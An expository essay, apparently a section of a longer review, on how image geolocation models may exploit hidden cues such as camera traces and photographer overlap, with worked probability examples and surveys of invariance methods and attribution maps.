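The gain is largest at the scale of continents, as expected from a cue related to longitude, and is far too consistent to be due to chance. But the upload time may not explain all of it. The second network also had extra layers and trained on additional photos, and its answers matched the true distribution of photos across cells more closely. Johns and colleagues do not report a version with the same extra training but no time inputs, which would have separated the effect of the upload time from that of the training.

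Part of the gain may have another explanation. The researchers split the photos randomly between training and testing, regardless of who had uploaded them. People often upload a whole trip at once, so photos from one trip could end up in both sets. Hour, weekday and month have 2,016 possible combinations, so a photo's combination could sometimes help the network recognise which trip it came from. The first comparison used only one photo per user, so it does not have this problem.

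A model that receives only pixels has no access to the hour of upload. The experiment is still relevant to the camera example because it shows that a real correlation can add little when a model already has the picture. Johns and colleagues suggest that a model might give such information more weight for indoor photos, where the scene gives fewer clues about location.

### The same photographer in training and testing

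Most photographers take many photos in a few places, often with one camera. If some of a photographer's pictures are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model can learn what that person's photos have in common and where they were taken. It might recognise a friend of the photographer, a hotel room, an editing style or a camera trace. If it then infers the location from who took the photo, the test overestimates how well it would do on photos by people who aren't in the training set.

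A person's other photos can help show where a photo was taken. Weyand and colleagues extended PlaNet to whole albums, which improved its performance by 50% compared with single photos. In their example, a photo of a croissant could have been taken anywhere, but a photo of the Eiffel Tower in the same album places it in Paris. Johns and colleagues used a simpler method, averaging the location estimates for all of a user's photos and assigning the result to every photo. This raised the share of photos placed within 750 km of their true location from 38.7% to 44.7%, a much larger gain than they got from using the upload time.

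In both experiments, the model received information about which photos belonged together. This is legitimate if the model will also have that information when it is used. Photographer overlap gives similar information to a model that is supposed to judge each photo alone.

The study by Wang and colleagues hints at this. They extended their Fashion 144k dataset from 12 locations to 164, which reduced the chance of a lucky guess from 8.3% to 0.6%, but the network's accuracy barely changed, from 39.2% to 38.3%. The researchers were surprised and looked more closely at the data. The added locations had fewer photos and significantly fewer uploaders, and the network seemed to do better on them than on the large ones.

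Photographer overlap would explain this result. People on Chictopia post pictures of themselves, so a location with few users may show the same faces, clothes and walls repeatedly. A network could identify the person and give the location paired with that person in training. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and another possibility is that small places look more distinctive. If overlap was responsible, cropping out the background would not have solved the problem, because the person remained in the picture.

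Developers use several checks to keep training and test photos apart, but not all of them address photographers:

- *Removing duplicates.* Weyand and colleagues removed any test photo that was nearly identical to a training photo. This stops a model from memorising the answer to a particular photo, but leaves different photos by the same person.
- *Keeping a distance.* OSV-5M has a buffer of 1 km between training and test locations. This prevents a model from recognising the exact spot, but someone who travels more than a kilometre can still have photos in both sets.
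- *Splitting by user.* A program assigns each person, with all of their photos, to either training or testing. This is the only one of these checks that directly prevents photographer overlap.

Ramos and colleagues split their photos by user when they trained probes to identify the camera's maker. Johns and colleagues did not, although they mention earlier work that used only one photo per user in each pass through the training data. That method limits the influence of prolific users, but it doesn't keep their photos out of the test set.

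Overlap between places is easier to measure than overlap between photographers. Haas and colleagues counted how many benchmark photos were taken within 100 metres of a photo in the Flickr collection that they and several earlier teams used for training. For four common benchmarks, including Im2GPS3k, the proportion was between 58% and 77%. For GWS15k it was only 8%, so PIGEOTTO's result there is stronger evidence that it can handle unfamiliar places. These percentages do not measure how many photographers the sets share, because two photos of the same famous bridge may be by different people.

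Very large training sets make photographer overlap more likely. Wei and colleagues trained one version of DIG on 44 million photos from YFCC100M and tested it on YFCC4k, a set of 4,000 photos from the same collection. They removed the test photos from the training set and noted that earlier researchers had not always done so for another benchmark, which may have inflated those scores. Even after this removal, the training set can still contain other pictures that the same photographers took on the same day.

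The results are what one would expect if such pictures helped. A version of DIG trained on 4.1 million photos beat the best earlier generative model by 7.7 percentage points at placing YFCC4k photos within 1 km. The version trained on 44 million photos, with ten times as much training as usual, beat it by 32.1 points. These results don't prove that such pictures helped, because a larger training set also covers more places and longer training may itself help. Repeating the test after removing all photos by the test photographers from the training set would show how much of the gain remains.

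A model needs a trace that many devices share to infer a country from a camera brand. If the same photographers appear in the training and test photos, it could also recognise a photographer from a trace of one particular phone, or from a rare combination of traces, such as an unusual lens with a certain editing program. Camera traces might therefore help a model in such a test even if brands were equally common everywhere.

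### Brands and countries

The popularity of phone brands almost certainly varies by country. Apple, for instance, has a much larger market share in the United States than in India. But market shares describe the phones people buy or own, so they are only a rough guide to which phones took the photos in a geolocation model's data. Tourists also bring their phones with them, so a brand may reflect where the photographer lives instead of where the photo was taken.

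PIGEOTTO's Flickr photos come from a collection that researchers assembled by 2016, when many people still used separate digital cameras. Any link PIGEOTTO learned between brand and country would reflect the devices of that period. Phone sales in 2026 can't show whether that link existed in its training data, and the model might apply an outdated pattern to new photos.

A better way to measure the link between device and country is to count the photos in the Hugging Face table of devices and countries. The table has 935,399 entries and gives the country for 41.5% of them. Among the first 43 entries that list a country, 12 of the 13 photos from the United States came from Apple devices (92%), compared with 23 of the 30 from elsewhere (77%). With so few photos, the difference could easily be chance.

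Counting the whole table would give a much more reliable answer. Its creators balanced the number of photos per manufacturer, so the table does not show how common each brand is, but it can still show whether the ratio between two brands differs from one country to another. Suppose the creators kept every Huawei photo but only one in ten Apple photos. The ratio of Apple to Huawei photos would be ten times too low in every country, so a ratio that was twice as high in Japan as in Germany would still be twice as high.

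The table also gives a country only for photos whose files still contained coordinates, and people who leave coordinates in their files may not be typical. It leans towards older phones as well. A count would therefore show how strongly brand and country are associated in web photos of this kind, and a developer would have to repeat it on the photos a particular model used.

### Whether the camera affects the estimate

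A geolocation model could plausibly use the camera's brand. PIGEON and PIGEOTTO start from CLIP, one of the encoders from which Ramos and colleagues could recover the brand. DIG combines embeddings from StreetCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further for geolocation, with embeddings from DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder. Both encoders stay frozen, so training DIG doesn't remove any camera information they contain.

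In PIGEON and PIGEOTTO, each cell's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, the same calculation a linear probe performs. If a weighted sum can recover the camera maker from an embedding, one can also raise the scores of cells in countries where that maker is common. Training would tend to do this if it reduced the error further than content cues already had. However, Haas and colleagues first trained their encoders on geographical captions, which could have weakened or strengthened the camera information.

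Camera traces could also affect location estimates through retrieval. Ramos and colleagues found that a photo's nearest neighbours are sometimes photos of other scenes taken with the same type of camera. If a geolocation model copies the location of the closest match, such a mistake would move its estimate to another place. This could happen even if camera brand and country were unrelated, in which case the camera would only add errors.

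PIGEON's uncertain cases are mild evidence against camera traces having a large effect on location guesses. A picture of a tunnel shows almost no scenery but still contains any traces the Street View camera leaves. If those traces strongly indicated location, the model should have been able to narrow down the country, yet tunnels were among the pictures it was least certain about. However, Street View equipment differs from tourists' phones, and a cue can shift an estimate slightly without making the model confident.

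None of these geolocation experiments changed the camera while keeping the scene the same, so they can't show whether the camera affects the location estimate. The closest evidence is still the retrieval test by Ramos and colleagues, which kept the scene the same but did not test geolocation.

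## When a chain of cues is sound and when it is overfitted

We can calculate how far a camera's brand should shift a location estimate, even without evidence that a geolocation model uses the brand. We can then use the result to tell a justified inference from an exaggerated one.

### The rule and its assumption

For the camera example, the rule is

P(country | blur) = Σ P(country | brand) · P(brand | blur)

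where the sum runs over all brands. For each brand, take the probability that it made the camera, multiply it by the share of that brand's photos that come from the country, and add up the results.

The exact formula uses P(country | brand, blur) instead of P(country | brand). Leaving out the blur assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the brand is known, the blur gives no further information about the country.

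The assumption can easily fail. If a company sold only its expensive phone in one country and only its cheap phone in another, and the two phones blurred photos differently, the blur could identify the country, which the brand alone could not do. The rule would then understate the evidence. Haze would also violate the assumption, because it softens photos from every brand.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Photos come equally often from two countries, Northland and Southland, and nobody travels. Brand A makes 60% of the phones in Northland and 20% of those in Southland. A model uses the blur to classify each phone as "A" or "not A", and it is right 80% of the time both for brand A phones and for other phones.

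| Share of a country's photos | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Brand A, read as "A" | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 |
| Another brand, misread as "A" | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 |
| All photos read as "A" | 0.56 | 0.32 |

A reading of "A" therefore gives odds of 0.56 to 0.32, or 1.75 to 1, in favour of Northland, which is a probability of 64%. The rule gives the same answer. After an "A" reading, there is a 73% chance that the phone is brand A, and 75% of brand A photos come from Northland, compared with 33% of photos from other brands. The probability that the photo comes from Northland is therefore 0.75 × 0.73 + 0.33 × 0.27, or 0.64.

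Knowing the brand for certain would have given 75%, so errors in reading it lowered the figure by 11 points. In general, every uncertain link weakens a chain. Brand A's share differs by 40 points between the countries, and the chance of an "A" reading differs by 60 points between brand A and other phones (80% against 20%). Multiplying these differences gives 24 points, the difference between 56% and 32% in the table. Another link as unreliable as the reading would reduce that difference to about 14 points.

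### Too much confidence

Now suppose that brand A made 90% of the Northland phones in the training sample, although its true share is 60%. For a model that learns this figure, the expected share of "A" readings among Northland's photos is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74%. The odds for Northland are then 0.74 to 0.32, which is a probability of 70%. The correct probability is still 64%, so the inference is sound, but overfitting has added six percentage points to the model's confidence.

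Chance can produce such a sample only if it is small. About one in 20 random samples of ten Northland phones would include nine or more of brand A, but a sample of 100 would almost never include 90 or more. If a large training set shows 90%, the likely cause is how the photos were collected, and the model's extra confidence is a shortcut rather than overfitting. Many researchers do not make this distinction. Bell and Wang note that papers commonly call a model overfitted if it relies on any correlation that fails at test time.

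The extra six points may not show up in a test of accuracy. With or without them, the model's best guess is Northland after an "A" reading and Southland after "not A", and it is right 62% of the time. The difference matters when there is other evidence. Suppose the landscape favours Southland by 2 to 1. With the correct odds for the brand, Northland's probability is 47%, so the best guess is Southland. With the exaggerated odds it is 54%, so the model wrongly ranks Northland as more likely.

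*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports an experiment with trucks and buses that controlled how closely the colour white went with trucks in the training photos. When the strength of this link was raised from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%. The researchers had built the imbalance into the data deliberately, so this was a shortcut rather than an accident of sampling.

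### Counting the same brand twice

A phone may leave several traces in a photo, such as its compression and sharpening. Suppose a model predicts the phone's brand separately from each of these two traces, each prediction is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. For one photo, both predictions are brand A.

If the phone is brand A, both readings are "A" with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it isn't, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two "A" readings therefore occur for 0.60 × 0.64 + 0.40 × 0.04 = 40% of Northland's photos and 0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 16% of Southland's. The correct odds are 2.5 to 1 in favor of Northland.

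Someone who treated the readings as separate evidence about the country would multiply 1.75 by 1.75 and get 3.06 to 1. This can't be right, because even certain knowledge of the brand justifies only 3 to 1. More readings make the error worse:

| Number of readings, all "A" | Correct odds | Odds from multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 5.36 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 269 |

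After ten readings, multiplication gives Northland a probability of 99.6%. The correct figure is 75%, because the readings leave no doubt about the brand, but the brand is only moderate evidence of the country.

Multiplication is correct under a condition that Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, state in a theorem. For two cues *S* and *U* and a label *Y* with two possible values,

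logit P(*Y* | *S*, *U*) = logit P(*Y* | *S*) + logit P(*Y* | *U*) − logit P(*Y*)

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. If both labels are equally likely to begin with, the last term is zero, and adding the logits is the same as multiplying the odds. The theorem requires the two cues to be independent given the label. The two readings are independent given the brand, but not given the country. If they were, both would be "A" for 0.56 × 0.56 = 31% of Northland's photos, and the actual figure is 40%, because both readings depend on the same phone.

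A network trained on both traces together can learn to give the second one less weight, because overconfident answers increase its training error. Double counting is more likely when people combine estimates they obtained separately. For example, an investigator might find the phone's brand in the photo's file, look up where that brand is common, and multiply this evidence by the output of a geolocation model that has already used the brand.

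### How long each link lasts

Eastwood and colleagues call a feature *stable* if P(label | feature) is the same in every environment, meaning every set of conditions in which the data might arise. All other features that help predict the label are *unstable*. For a chain, it is more useful to examine each link separately and ask what would change it:

| Kind of link | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
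| Physical | A lens design produces a certain blur | When the company changes the lens or the software |
| Slowly drifting | Brand A makes 60% of the phones in Northland | Over several years, as people replace their phones |
| Peculiar to the dataset | The company that supplied the Northland photos used only brand A | On photos from any other supplier |
| Memorised single item | A scratched lens appears in training photos from one village | On everyone else's photos, or when the owner travels |

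A single chain can contain several kinds of link. Suppose a network recognises the blur of a particular lens, infers brand A and then gives Northland a higher probability as the location. The link from lens to blur is physical, but the link from brand to country depends partly on market shares, which change over time, and partly on who supplied the training photos.

The chain fails if any necessary link fails, but the size of the error depends on how much that link changes. If brand A's share in Northland fell from 60% to 50%, an "A" reading would justify a 61% probability of Northland, and a model that still gave 64% would be only slightly overconfident. If the shares in the two countries were reversed, the correct probability would be 36%, and the model's best guess would be wrong more often than right.

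Even the physical link between blur and brand can change when brands' shares of photos change. Optics determine P(blur | brand), the probability that a given brand's lenses produce a given blur, but the rule uses P(brand | blur), which also depends on how common the brand is. In the worked example, brand A accounts for 40% of all photos, so an "A" reading is correct 73% of the time. If brand A accounted for only 10%, the reading would be correct 31% of the time with the same lenses. A developer who knows the new shares can correct for this without retraining the part of the model that recognises blur.

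*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) studies chains of this kind, in which one link varies and another stays fixed. In its main example, a model predicts how members of a panel answer moral questions. The intermediate variable is each member's values, which are not in the data. The question is some evidence of who is answering, and so of their values, but this link differs between a panel of pragmatists and a panel of idealists. The same question and values lead to the same answer on every panel.

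### Useful features that people can't see

Researchers disagree about whether developers should remove unstable cues from a model. One argument for keeping them is that they may contain real information, even if they look like noise to a person.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provided the best-known evidence. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes affect features that really predict the label. Many researchers had previously attributed such errors to quirks of high-dimensional data or of a limited training sample.

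They define a feature *f* as *useful* if it correlates with the label *y*, which is +1 or −1:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is *robust* if it still correlates with the label after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed to each picture, and *non-robust* if it doesn't. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish them, because both reduce the error.

To test whether non-robust features alone are enough, the researchers altered every photo in a training set. They might take a photo of a dog, pick the label "cat" at random and change the photo very slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat. The photo still looked like a dog to people, but the researchers labelled it "cat" in the new training set. In a second version, each class had one fixed replacement, so every dog photo might be labelled "cat". This is a stricter test, because a network that learned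 to call dog shapes "cat" would mislabel normal photos of dogs.

They trained new networks on the altered photos and tested them on normal photos with the correct labels:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photos, random new label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photos, fixed new label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

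CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The networks had learned something from the invisible changes that also helped on new photos, which rules out overfitting as the explanation. They could still have relied on shortcuts, because the test photos came from the same collections as the training photos. The researchers didn't look for camera traces, although a phone's compression texture would be a plausible non-robust feature.

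Later work suggests that these features are a mixture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that look meaningless but accompany meaningful ones from patterns that are artefacts of the dataset. The artefacts seem more likely to fail on photos from outside that dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive features from those that only exploit blind spots in one trained network. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that the second kind exists.

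### The case for invariance

The argument for removing unstable cues is about the worst case, and Nastl and Hardt (2024) set it out in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* before testing it. If the process that produces the label stays the same while everything else may change by any amount, a predictor that uses only the direct causes of the label has the lowest possible worst-case error. A model that also uses other features can do worse if those features change enough. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that no predictor has a guarantee if the new conditions can differ arbitrarily from the old, so some assumption about what stays the same is unavoidable.

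Taken literally, a rule of using only causes would leave a geolocation model with almost nothing, because the cues in a photo are effects of its location, much as symptoms are effects of a disease. The location influences the road signs, the plants and the phones that people own. Stability is the more useful criterion here, because phone brands and road signs differ in how stable their links to the location are.

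*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) is a method that tries to find stable features automatically. A developer divides the training data into environments, for instance by supplier, and trains the model to minimise

Σ [*R*ₑ + λ · ‖∇*R*ₑ‖²]

where the sum runs over the environments and *R*ₑ is the error in environment *e*. The gradient ∇*R*ₑ shows how much the error in that environment would change if the final classifier, which all environments share, were adjusted slightly. If it is zero everywhere, no environment would gain from a small adjustment of its own. The constant λ sets how much this matters compared with accuracy.

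The method works only if the unstable links vary within the training data, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) emphasises. If brand A had a share of 60% in Northland and 20% in Southland in every supplier's photos, nothing in the data would lead IRM to reject the brand. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) presents a theorem along these lines, showing that when the training environments are very similar and a spurious feature gives a low error, the penalty may stay small in all of them and become large only in the test environment. Collecting more unlabelled photos doesn't solve this, because the pictures alone don't show which features are stable, as *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes.

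An expert may already know which cue to exclude. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) gives the example of a tumour classifier, whose output should not depend on which hospital scanner took the image. Its method trains the model to represent both examples in a pair the same way when they have the same content but differ in one unwanted property. The pairs often make up less than 3% of the training data. For camera traces, a developer could use photos of one scene from two cameras, like those Ramos and colleagues took for their retrieval test.

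However, a method can also remove properties that are stable and useful. According to *GRIT* (2025), which also uses pairs, the pairs must avoid this while still covering the unstable properties that matter. For instance, if one camera in each pair also had a narrower field of view, the model might learn to ignore details at the edge of the scene. *DivIL* (2025) describes a related problem, "over-invariance". In an artificial dataset with eight stable and eight spurious dimensions, invariance methods learned some of the stable features less well than others.

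### What removal costs

Invariance methods have often done no better than ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods on seven image datasets, each with several environments, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best published results.

Nastl and Hardt compared models trained on all available features with models trained only on features that almost certainly influence the outcome. They used 16 prediction tasks based on tables of data about health, work, education and similar subjects. In every task, the models with all the features were more accurate, under both the original conditions and new ones. Adding effects of the outcome to its causes improved accuracy under new conditions. In predicting diabetes, for example, education counts as a cause and high blood pressure as an effect.

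Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that this doesn't contradict the theory. In the three datasets they re-examined, many of the supposed causes had links to the outcome that changed a lot between environments, while many other features had links that hardly changed. They illustrated the point with simulated data,

*y* = *a*·*x* + *s*·(**b** · **r**) + noise

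in which *x* is a cause of the outcome *y*, and **r** is a set of other features. They trained linear models with *s* = 1. When *s* was also 1 in the test, the model with all the features was more accurate. When *s* was −1, so that the other links were reversed, the model that used only the cause did better.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *When Shifts Happen*. A hidden variable may influence both the features and the outcome, and its distribution may differ between environments. Features that are neither causes nor effects of the outcome can still carry information about the hidden variable and so improve the prediction. The table shows accuracy under new conditions for three methods, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Features are grouped as in Nastl and Hardt's study, and the "possible causes" column includes the clear causes.

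| Accuracy under new conditions (%) | Clear causes only | All possible causes | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

Every method was least accurate when it used only the clear causes. Adding the possible causes produced nearly all of the gain or more for XGBoost and the ordinary neural network, but only about half for IRM.

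These studies of features use tables in which each column has a known meaning, but photos have no column for the camera's brand that developers of image models could delete. Removing cues can make image models less accurate too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that when Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training data, networks became less vulnerable to adversarial examples but also less accurate on normal photos. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers trained two vision-language models further on sets with different proportions of examples containing misleading cues. As the proportion rose, both models improved on types of misleading cue they had not trained on but got worse on examples without such cues.

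A few labelled photos from the new conditions can help a developer decide. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) worked out how many are needed for linear models. If two candidate models differ in mean squared error by Δ under the new conditions, a developer needs on the order of 1/Δ labelled examples from those conditions to reliably get the benefit of the better one. No algorithm can do this with far fewer, even if it has unlimited training data from the old conditions.

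In the worked example, a model that ignores the brand and always gives 50% has a mean squared error of 0.250, while one that uses the brand correctly has an error of 0.235. The difference is about 0.015, so a developer would need very roughly 70 labelled photos to choose between them, though the theorem doesn't specify a constant factor. If the shares had been reversed, the difference would be larger and fewer photos would be enough. Kostin and colleagues similarly conclude that knowing which features are stable helps most when conditions change a lot.

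### Adjusting the cue instead of removing it

Eastwood and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the unstable cue but relearns what it means under new conditions, without labels from those conditions. The method relies on a second classifier that uses only stable features.

In the worked example, suppose a landscape classifier is right 75% of the time in both countries, and a developer has many new photos of unknown origin. The method then works as follows:

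1. Use the landscape classifier to give every photo a provisional label. About a quarter of these labels are wrong.
2. Find how often photos with an "A" reading have the provisional label "Northland". With the original market shares, the answer is 56.8%.
3. Correct for the classifier's errors. If ε₀ and ε₁ are its accuracies on the two countries, the corrected probability is (0.568 + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1) = 0.318 / 0.5, or 64%.
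4. Combine the corrected cue with the landscape. If a photo's landscape favours Northland by 3 to 1 and its brand reading by 1.75 to 1, the combined odds are 5.25 to 1, or 84%.

If the market shares were reversed, the second step would give 43.2% and the third 36%, so the model would treat brand A as evidence for Southland. The proof of the correction formula uses the same reasoning as the rule for a chain, with the true country as the intermediate variable.

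The researchers tested this on artificial data with a stable feature that was right 75% of the time. An unstable feature was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments but 10% of the time in the test. A model trained the ordinary way relied on the unstable feature and scored 9.9%. A model trained with IRM gave no weight to it and scored 74.9%. A model trained with the new method learned to reverse it and scored 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%.

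The gains on real pictures were smaller. On a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method was best or joint best in three of the four styles. The largest gain over ordinary training was on sketches, from 65.4% to 71.8%. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, it had no clear advantage over other well-tuned methods.

The method assumes that the stable and unstable cues are independent given the label. This assumption would fail if Northland's cities had both distinctive buildings and more brand A phones than its countryside. The landscape and the brand would then carry some of the same information, and multiplying their odds would count it twice. The assumption may be stricter than necessary, since the method still scored 88.6% on artificial data that violated it.

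The method also needs a stable classifier that gives accurate probabilities, which Eastwood and colleagues call perhaps the greatest challenge in using it. If the landscape classifier had learned to use camera traces, its provisional labels would tend to confirm the old link between brand and country. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar failure in other methods that train on provisional labels, where spurious correlations make some of the labels wrong and the errors spread during training.

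### Right answers on improper grounds

Some people would object to a model using even a perfectly calibrated cue to name the right country if the cue has nothing to do with the place in the photo. Bell and Wang illustrate a strict form of this view with the tench, a freshwater fish. When a classifier labels a photo "tench", only the pixels of the fish count as relevant. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

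The objection is about more than taste, because in the worked example a model that uses only the brand reading makes far more errors for some people than for others. It is right 62% of the time overall, but it names the wrong country 80% of the time both for people in Southland who own a brand A phone and for people in Northland who own another brand. Together, these two groups took 30% of the photos. For everyone else, the model is right 80% of the time. Random guessing would be right only 50% of the time, but it would be equally accurate for every group. Better market data can't remove the model's uneven accuracy, which comes from judging individual photos by what most people in a country own.

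*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* raises the question of whether people would use such features themselves if they could see them. For a camera's brand, the answer probably depends on the purpose. For example, someone checking whether the buildings in a photo match the place named in its caption needs a location estimate based on the buildings rather than the camera.

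## Why analysts miss a chain of cues

An analyst who wants to know what a geolocation model relies on can look at the photos, mark the pixels that influenced the output, change the input and watch the answer, or examine the network's internal units. Asking a vision-language model to explain itself in words is another option, with problems of its own. There is a case for thinking that a chain of cues can escape all of the other methods. It rests on four premises:

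- People can't see the cue.
- An attribution map shows where a model responds but not what it responds to, and a camera trace covers the whole picture.
- Each cue adds little to the answer.
- The intermediate variable has no label inside the network and may involve many units at once.

Each premise blocks one of the analyst's methods, so an exception to any of them may be enough to expose the chain.

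### Cues that people can't see

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do it, using three collections totaling about 680,000 chest X-rays. The labels were the patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treated as a social category rather than a biological one. In the main test, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new X-rays from the collection a network was trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on X-rays from the other two.

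The researchers then looked for the cue. They removed information from the X-rays, and they also tested whether a few facts about the patients could predict race without any image:

| Information available to the classifier | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
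| X-ray without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

None of these tests isolated the cue. In most cases, the model did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image. A filter that kept only coarse shading had little effect on accuracy until the pictures were badly degraded. With a filter that kept only fine detail, accuracy stayed high even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays.

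Disease may be part of the explanation, because a network trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. But it can't be the main cue, because the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.95 on X-rays with no abnormal findings.

Gichoya and colleagues knew a cue existed, had a label for every patient and could train as many networks as they liked. An analyst inspecting a finished geolocation model has a harder task, because nobody has told them that there is a cue to find.

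However, these networks were trained to recognise race. Their success shows that X-rays contain information about race, but not that a network trained to diagnose disease would use it. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network on 11 disease labels, froze it and then trained a race classifier on its embeddings. The classifier's AUC was 0.64, well below the AUCs of networks trained directly on race, although the two studies used different samples and groups. The paper also describes earlier work by Glocker and colleagues, in which networks trained on disease encoded race about as well as a network trained on everyday pictures. This suggests that the disease networks had learned to use race only slightly, if at all.

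A cue that people can't see may still be measurable. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found no usable signal of race in average brightness alone. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) then tested whether the information lay in the full range of grey levels rather than the anatomy. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Burns and colleagues could identify race from the histogram, which records only how many pixels have each brightness. A radiologist looking at ribs and lungs would not notice this cue, but a program can easily compute it.

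Some of the cues probably come from how hospitals take the X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen cite evidence that the angle of the X-ray is a major contributor. In *RadDiff* (2026), researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, selected the ones it was most confident about and used a program to describe the differences between groups in words. They concluded that race prediction relies largely on non-biological confounders. But Gichoya and colleagues also found that their networks still recognised race after training on X-rays from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Four years after the original study, researchers have proposed several possible cues but haven't agreed on an explanation.

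The clearest example of a chain comes from heart ultrasound. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, including videos from other hospitals, but predicted race less accurately and less consistently. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race by first predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The researchers could find this because they already had a list of likely intermediate characteristics.

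### What an attribution map marks

The simplest attribution map uses the gradient. For each pixel, a program computes how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly, and displays larger values as brighter spots. The map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, but not which property of the image mattered there.

Such a map favours cues that occupy a small area. Suppose that a road sign and a compression texture have the same total effect on an output. The sign covers 500 pixels, while the texture covers all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. If each effect is spread evenly over its pixels, each pixel of the sign has about 100 times the effect of a pixel of the texture, so the map shows the sign clearly and the texture only as a faint haze.

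Camera traces that vary across a picture can make an attribution map more misleading than even ones. Sharpening changes a picture most at edges and in detailed areas, such as leaves, poles and lettering. A model responding to the scene would also use these areas, so we can't tell from PIGEON's attribution maps whether the model responded to the plants and signs or to the camera's sharpening of them.

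*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested attribution maps on networks with known faults. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or named dog breeds. For each faulty network, the researchers added one artificial cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all the training pictures of one class.

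To check that each network used its cue, they added the cue to clean pictures that the network had not assigned to the cue's class and measured what share switched to that class. They considered a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

The correct map for a faulty network would mark only the cue. The researchers compared the actual maps with this ideal, using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across four common types of map:

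| Task | Similarity to the ideal map, hospital tag | Similarity to the ideal map, background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.29–0.35 |

The maps generally found the tag and did similarly on stripes, but they did badly on blur. The size of the difference is uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same blur test on hand X-rays. The lower figures are probably right, since they match the paper's description of every type of map as struggling with blur.

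The blur in this experiment was also easier to locate than a camera trace would be. It affected only the background, so a correct map could highlight that region. Blur from a lens affects the subject too, so no map could separate the blur from the subject by location.

Attribution maps could also give false positives. When the researchers showed tagged pictures to normal networks, which didn't use the tag, the maps still resembled a map of the tag, with similarity scores from 0.41 to 0.81. A bright spot on a map is therefore weak evidence on its own that a network uses a cue, even a visible one.

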